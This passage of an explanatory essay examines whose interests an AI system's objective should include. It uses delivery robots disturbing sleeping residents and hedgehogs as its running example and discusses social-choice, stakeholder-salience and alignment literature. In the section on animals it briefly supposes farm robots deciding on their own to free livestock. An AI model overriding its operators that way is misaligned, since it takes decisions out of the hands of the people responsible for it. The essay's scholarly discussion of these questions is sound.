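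Even without any remedy, one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, harmed the absent team in at most 1.4% of its favours on these tasks, because it often found the safe alternative. It may have worked out from the shared code which services relied on a file. If so, an agent can sometimes protect a party that its instructions don't mention, provided that the material it examines contains evidence of that party.

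Other researchers have adapted the older penalties. *LCO* (2026) describes an agent's choice at each step as a balance between progress on its proxy objective and a penalty for side effects. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary rewards of attainable utility preservation with scores from other evaluators, such as smaller models. They also raise the penalty's weight after each observed failure. Residents' sleepless nights will not raise that weight unless someone records them as failures.

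### Two streets with the same data

Suppose the robots' software records only their positions, their batteries, the day's orders and a road map. The data would then be the same whether the houses on Mill Lane were empty or full of sleeping people. Each of these methods calculates its penalties, forecasts or uncertainty estimates from this data, so it would send the robots to the same place in both cases. If the system represents neither a party nor that party's surroundings, these methods can protect the party only by luck.

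Representing the surroundings is often much easier than listing the people in them. If the company put microphones on its robots and limited the noise that reached any building, it would protect babies, night nurses and guests at the hostel behind the depot without naming any of them. But if the motors also gave off ultrasound, which hedgehogs can hear and people cannot, microphones that pick up only the sounds people hear would miss it, and the limit would not protect the hedgehogs.

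## Who should be included, and who decides?

Suppose the delivery company fits its robots with better microphones and learns that ultrasound from the motors disturbs the hedgehogs in Mill Lane. Its engineers now know the hedgehogs are affected, but they still don't know whether a parcel should ever arrive late to avoid disturbing them. They can't settle that by measuring more, because it depends on standing, or whose interests should count. Leaving the hedgehogs out also requires a view on that question.

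### Decisions that designers cannot delegate

Some AI researchers have hoped to avoid choosing whose values count by building systems that follow the values of society as a whole. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this doesn't work, because society has no single set of values for a system to find. The values the system ends up with depend on whose views are included, how those views are measured, and how they are combined. A developer makes all three decisions when training a reward model on human judgements.

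| Decision | Question | How the developer settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Whose values count? | By choosing the raters |
| Measurement | How can we find out what they value? | By asking them to compare pairs of answers |
| Aggregation | How should we combine their values? | By fitting one score to everybody's comparisons |

Developers may not notice that they are making these decisions. Baum (a different Baum) and Slavkovik point out in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods often combine people's values only implicitly.

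How values are measured can change the result even when everyone agrees whose values count. Some environmentalists drive fast. A self-driving car that learned from their driving would speed, whereas one that learned from their answers to a questionnaire would save energy. Studies of how much people discount the future have produced annual rates from −6% to infinity. An infinite rate gives future losses no weight, while a rate of −6% makes a night's sleep lost a hundred years from now count almost 490 times as much as one lost tonight.

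Combining the groups' preferences can fail to produce an answer. Suppose the robots could wait in the lane, at the depot or in a school car park. Customers prefer the lane, then the depot, then the car park. Residents prefer the depot, then the car park, then the lane. Guests at the hostel behind the depot prefer the car park, then the lane, then the depot. If each group has one vote, the lane beats the depot, the depot beats the car park, and the car park beats the lane. The French theorist Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Weighing how strongly each group feels could break the cycle, but only if someone can compare one group's feelings with another's.

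Any vote requires a prior decision about who has standing. If the company asked its customers whether the residents should count, it would already have decided that customers may vote on this and residents may not. Letting the residents vote too would assume that they count, which is the question being voted on. Baum compares this to the history of women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began when men voted for it. An incomplete electorate can therefore reach the right result. But the men's vote could not justify excluding women from that vote, and if the men had refused, women could not have voted against the decision.

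A system that adopts society's values also gives people a reason to change who belongs to society. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, imagines an AI system that follows the values of everyone currently alive. Someone could bias it by killing people who disagree with them. Ruling this out requires a separate ethical standard, which cannot come from adding up society's values.

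Baum uses "standing" to mean that a system includes someone's ethical views. Hedgehogs presumably have no ethical views, but they can have interests. A designer could therefore skip the vote and adopt an ethical theory, such as welfare maximisation, but would still have to decide whose welfare to count.

### Criteria for choosing

Managers have long had to decide which stakeholders deserve their attention. In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) classify stakeholders by power, legitimacy and urgency, and expect managers to give more attention to those with more of these attributes. Groups with legitimate, urgent claims but no power have to rely on powerful allies or on managers' goodwill. Their examples include the residents and wildlife harmed by the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. The sleepers in Mill Lane are in much the same position.

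This explains whom managers notice, which is a poor guide to whom they should notice. Power is the clearest problem, because residents' sleep matters just as much when they can't stop the robots. Legitimacy sounds fairer, but *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) defines it as influence that seems justifiable even to those whose behaviour it affects. Managers who don't feel responsible for the residents' sleep could therefore deny that the residents' claim is legitimate.

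The researcher Gloria Miller proposed adding a fourth criterion, harm, which is how badly a project could affect someone's interests. Under this criterion, the residents count as stakeholders whatever the managers think of them. Jauhar and colleagues include cancer patients among the stakeholders in a diagnostic system for the same reason, alongside the doctors and data scientists who have power and expertise. It is less clear how well such criteria work in practice. Miller (2022) had not validated a related model of accountability on real projects.

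A broader principle, which political theorists have debated at length, is that everyone affected by a decision should have their interests counted. It captures the intuition behind "no taxation without representation". One difficulty is that who is affected depends on the options. The hostel guests have a stake only if the company considers using the depot, so the company would need to consider everyone any option might affect. The principle also seems to include too many people. A rival courier may lose customers to the robots, but few people would want the robots to slow down for the courier's sake.

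Douglas et al. (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, suggest a way to distinguish the courier from the residents. They consider a person to be at ethical risk if that person depends on someone else's decisions about an AI system and could suffer when the decision-maker neglects a responsibility towards them. The courier can cut prices or buy robots, but the residents can do little except wait for the company to move its robots, so the case for including the residents' interests in the objective is stronger.

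All of these criteria leave room for judgement. Jauhar and colleagues admit that their classifications are subjective and that project managers usually have the authority to decide who counts as a stakeholder. They suggest that legislation could define the stakeholders for some systems, which would at least move the decision to legislators, whom voters can remove from office.

### Four hard cases

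The criteria give different answers for groups that cannot take part in a decision, or that might abuse it.

| Group | Power, legitimacy and urgency | Harm | All affected interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future people | No power, and their claims seldom look urgent | Counts foreseeable harm to them | Includes them, possibly in enormous numbers |
| Animals | No power, and people dispute their legitimacy | Counts them if they can suffer | Includes every animal that has interests |
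| AI systems | Possibly great power, but unclear legitimacy | Counts them only if things can go badly for them | Includes them only if they have interests |
| People who would misuse the system | Often power and urgency, but no legitimacy | Counts their losses and those of their victims | Includes them, since a refusal affects them |

Future people often want what present people want. Whoever lives in Mill Lane in a hundred years will want to sleep, so a lasting rule that protects today's residents protects them too. Their interests conflict when people alive now benefit from something that harms later generations. Baum cites a study in which a self-driving car's programming changed its energy efficiency by 13%. A car that learned only from its passengers might favour speed, and later generations would live with the pollution. Children are also missing from electorates, but most have parents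 who vote with them in mind, while people born in 300 years have nobody so close to them. Giving each future person the same weight as a living person creates the opposite problem, because Earth may stay habitable for billions of years and future people could be numerous enough to dominate every decision with lasting effects.

For animals, the choice of whom a system learns from can matter as much as the choice to include them. Robots already manage livestock on some farms. Baum warns that robots taught only by farm managers could treat animals worse than human farmhands do, because farmhands sometimes feel sorry for the animals. Robots that also took account of the animals' behaviour might find gentler methods that cost nothing. They would also face trade-offs, and in an extreme case might decide they should free the animals. Scientists are less sure which simpler animals can suffer. A designer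 could multiply an animal's weight by the probability that it is sentient, but insects are so numerous that even a small probability could have a large effect.

An AI system's influence does not settle whether it should itself be included as a stakeholder. Pirozzi (2026), in *Stakeholders in the AI Era*, accepts that AI systems have no goals or interests of their own, but proposes assessing their part in projects by the same criteria as people's, including interest and influence. A planning program's influence gives engineers good reason to study it, but no reason to care how it fares. If some future system did have interests, excluding it would be hard to defend. The legal scholar Hubbard would give legal standing to an AI with complex interaction skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue group benefits, and Baum thinks moral standing should require less. The computer scientist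 Yampolskiy would prefer that nobody build such a system.

Even if an AI system deserves to be included, including it is risky because it can be copied. In a town of 10,000 people, a company running 990,000 copies of an AI system would control 99% of the votes if every resident and every copy had one vote. Giving the copies one vote to share would prevent this, but it would be unfair if the copies had separate interests.

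People who would misuse a system also have ordinary interests. Someone who wants an assistant to find a former partner's new address may also need medical advice and safe roads. It therefore makes more sense to give no weight to the aim of hurting somebody than to exclude the person altogether. The economist John Harsanyi took a similar view of malicious preferences. Designers still have to decide which aims are malicious, and Baum notes how much ideas of madness have changed over the centuries. Sometimes designers can limit harmful influence without excluding anything. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned obscenities on Twitter because a vocal minority kept teaching it, and giving each person an equal say, however often they wrote to it, might have prevented that.

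### Should an assistant simply serve its principal?

Some people would argue that an assistant's objective need not include any of these groups. A lawyer works for the client and leaves the other side's interests to the opposing lawyer and the judge. Clients can speak frankly and rely on the advice because they know the lawyer works for them. By this reasoning, a dispatcher's assistant should plan the fastest deliveries the law allows, and the council should decide how much noise to allow. If the firm that trained the assistant built its own view of residents' interests into every plan, it would be setting noise policy for thousands of towns, and residents could not vote it out as they can their councillors.

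Charging companies for the harm they cause could also achieve much of what including the affected people in the objective would. Suppose each extra on-time parcel is worth £2 to the delivery company, and the council charges it £1 for every person the robots wake. Waiting in Mill Lane gains eight parcels, worth £16, but wakes thirty people, which costs £30. An assistant that considers only the company's profit would therefore choose the depot.

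Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of its effects on others. It has social alignment if it pursues society's goals and takes account of everyone it affects. They imagine a developer called Mark, whose recommendation model makes a social network's users more politically polarised. If Mark is dismayed to learn this, the model lacks direct alignment. If he knows and carries on, it has direct alignment but lacks social alignment. The model could be identical in both cases. Pointing out the polarisation might be enough in the first case, but changing Mark's behaviour in the second would take a law, a tax or public pressure.

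Korinek and Balwit accept much of the case for relying on society's rules to protect outsiders. They don't want to eliminate every externality, and they allow a company's AI system to harm competitors within the rules, which is why the robots may ignore the rival courier. Rules that bind operators also limit what they can do with AI, so a civilian must not program a robot to kill. These rules would suffice if every operator followed society's norms and every system did exactly what its operator wanted. Neither is reliably true, so Korinek and Balwit also favour rules that apply directly to AI systems. Such rules can be easier to enforce. For example, checking a lending algorithm for bias is easier than checking the decisions of many loan officers.

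Social alignment is a weaker requirement than its name suggests, however. Since people disagree, Korinek and Balwit require a system to respect only the rankings on which society generally agrees. Nearly everyone would agree that robots must not block a fire station's doors. But if people have no settled view on whether the robots should wait in the lane or at the depot, a socially aligned system may choose either. Most people would probably side with the sleepers if asked, but society's agreed rankings are unlikely to include the interests of a group that nobody has noticed.

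A common reply to the lawyer argument is that legislators act too slowly. This is most convincing when AI makes something much easier to do. Korinek and Balwit point out that legal limits on mass surveillance were hardly necessary when watching people took so much labour. The reply is less convincing for familiar harms such as noise at night, which many councils already limit. Regulators can also move quickly when a harm is obvious, as they did over Grok's sexualised pictures, though too late for the people already depicted.

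Law and markets don't protect everyone an AI system affects. Animals can't sue, people not yet born can't vote, and residents who don't know that a chatbot's choice affected their street won't complain to its developer. Law may also deal poorly with harm spread across a neighbourhood. Kaminski and Malgieri write in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* that privacy law has long focused on individuals, though they see a shift towards recognising harm to groups.

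Lawyers have duties to outsiders too. They may not help a client commit fraud, and American lawyers can generally break a confidence to prevent a death. A client's opponents often have their own lawyers, but nobody in the dispatcher's conversation represents the residents of Mill Lane. The residents could ask an assistant to help them write to the council, but they would first need to know what was waking them and why.

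The case for including a group in the objective is therefore strongest when little else protects it. The rival courier needs no term, and the residents have less need of one if the council enforces a good noise rule. The hedgehogs and people in the distant future have the least other protection.

### Misalignment with the wrong people

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats whose interests count as a separate axis of misalignment. LaCroix uses "principals" more broadly than usual, to include anyone a system affects. The other two axes are objectives, where a system's formal goal is a poor proxy for the real one, and information, where people cannot observe or verify what the system does. Improvement on one axis need not help on another. For example, the delivery company could perfect its formula for punctual parcels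 and publish every robot's position while its robots still kept residents awake.

This helps explain how engineers and neighbours can disagree about whether an objective is faulty. The robots' objective may be exactly what the company intended and still be badly wrong by the town's standards. LaCroix argues that it makes no sense to call a complex system aligned without saying for whom.

A bad proxy can be harder to fix when the people it affects are left out. Some police forces use software to predict where crime will occur, using past arrests as a proxy. But arrests partly reflect where officers already patrol, so the software sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, and they make more arrests there. The people who live in those neighbourhoods are the least able to get the software corrected.

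LaCroix hypothesizes that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, are used in more settings and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, is comparatively easy to align because it has a narrow, measurable goal and few direct stakeholders. LaCroix concludes that institutions need to let affected communities contest a system's objectives throughout its use.

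### Practical objections

Including everyone could make an objective unworkable. LaCroix acknowledges that adding stakeholders complicates the objective and can make it less accurate. If developers accepted only rules that everyone endorsed, they would have hardly any rules left. For example, if fifty groups each independently accepted 90% of proposed rules, all fifty would accept only about one rule in 200 ($0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$).

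This objection is strong against requiring unanimity but weaker against protecting more people. Korinek and Balwit suggest that society can often agree on a few rights while leaving other choices open. For example, a limit on noise at bedroom windows can be set without negotiating separately with each group it protects. Rights can still conflict, as when a patient needs medicine delivered at night, so somebody has to decide which exceptions to allow.

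Surrogates may also misrepresent those they speak for. Baum notes that designers who try to infer a cow's values must make sweeping assumptions because they don't know what it is like to be a cow. A surrogate may have other loyalties. Jauhar and colleagues suggest that officials may be legitimate proxies for marginalised groups, but an official who had approved the robots would be a poor choice to speak for Mill Lane.

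An inaccurate surrogate can still be better than none. The depot scores higher than the lane once waking a person counts as worse than losing about 0.27 on-time parcels, so a surrogate who put the figure at half a parcel and one who put it at five would both move the robots to the depot. But the larger figure would wrongly block a night run that woke one person to deliver four parcels of medicine. Engineers can reduce such errors by consulting several surrogates with different loyalties and checking their claims against observable facts, such as how many hedgehogs still cross the lane.

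Consultation can also be cosmetic. Many organisations, including the OECD and the UN, now recommend involving stakeholders in AI development, according to *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025). But the word "stakeholder" is little evidence of real involvement. In *Who's at stake?*, Taylor, Vollmer and colleagues (2025) studied 194 British government documents. They note that policymakers use the word as a marker of engagement with the wider public, and ask what it does in practice. Sloane and colleagues warned in 2020 of "participation-washing", in which organisations use people's involvement to make a project look fairer than it is. Birhane and colleagues (2022) found it unclear what meaningful participation in AI should involve.

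*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* proposes a ladder of participation in which people first need enough information to decide whether to take part, then a real chance to refuse, and then some power over the result. It cites a review which found that many participatory projects had tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. Its own evidence comes from interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. Interviewees had to have taken part in AI work or advocacy in the previous two years, which excluded people whose only connection to AI was being affected by it.

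The timing of a consultation can also limit its influence. Jauhar and colleagues recommend involving non-experts mainly at the beginning and end of a project, because explaining the technical work in between takes time, though they allow exceptions for urgent concerns. But a group of stakeholders can also be left out in the middle, when developers choose raters and candidate answers, and its members may not know enough about those choices to raise a concern.

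Before inviting the residents to a meeting, the delivery company could write down which answers would make it move the robots. After the meeting, it could publish its decision and reasons. If no answer would make it move the robots, it should tell the residents so and let them take their complaint to the council.
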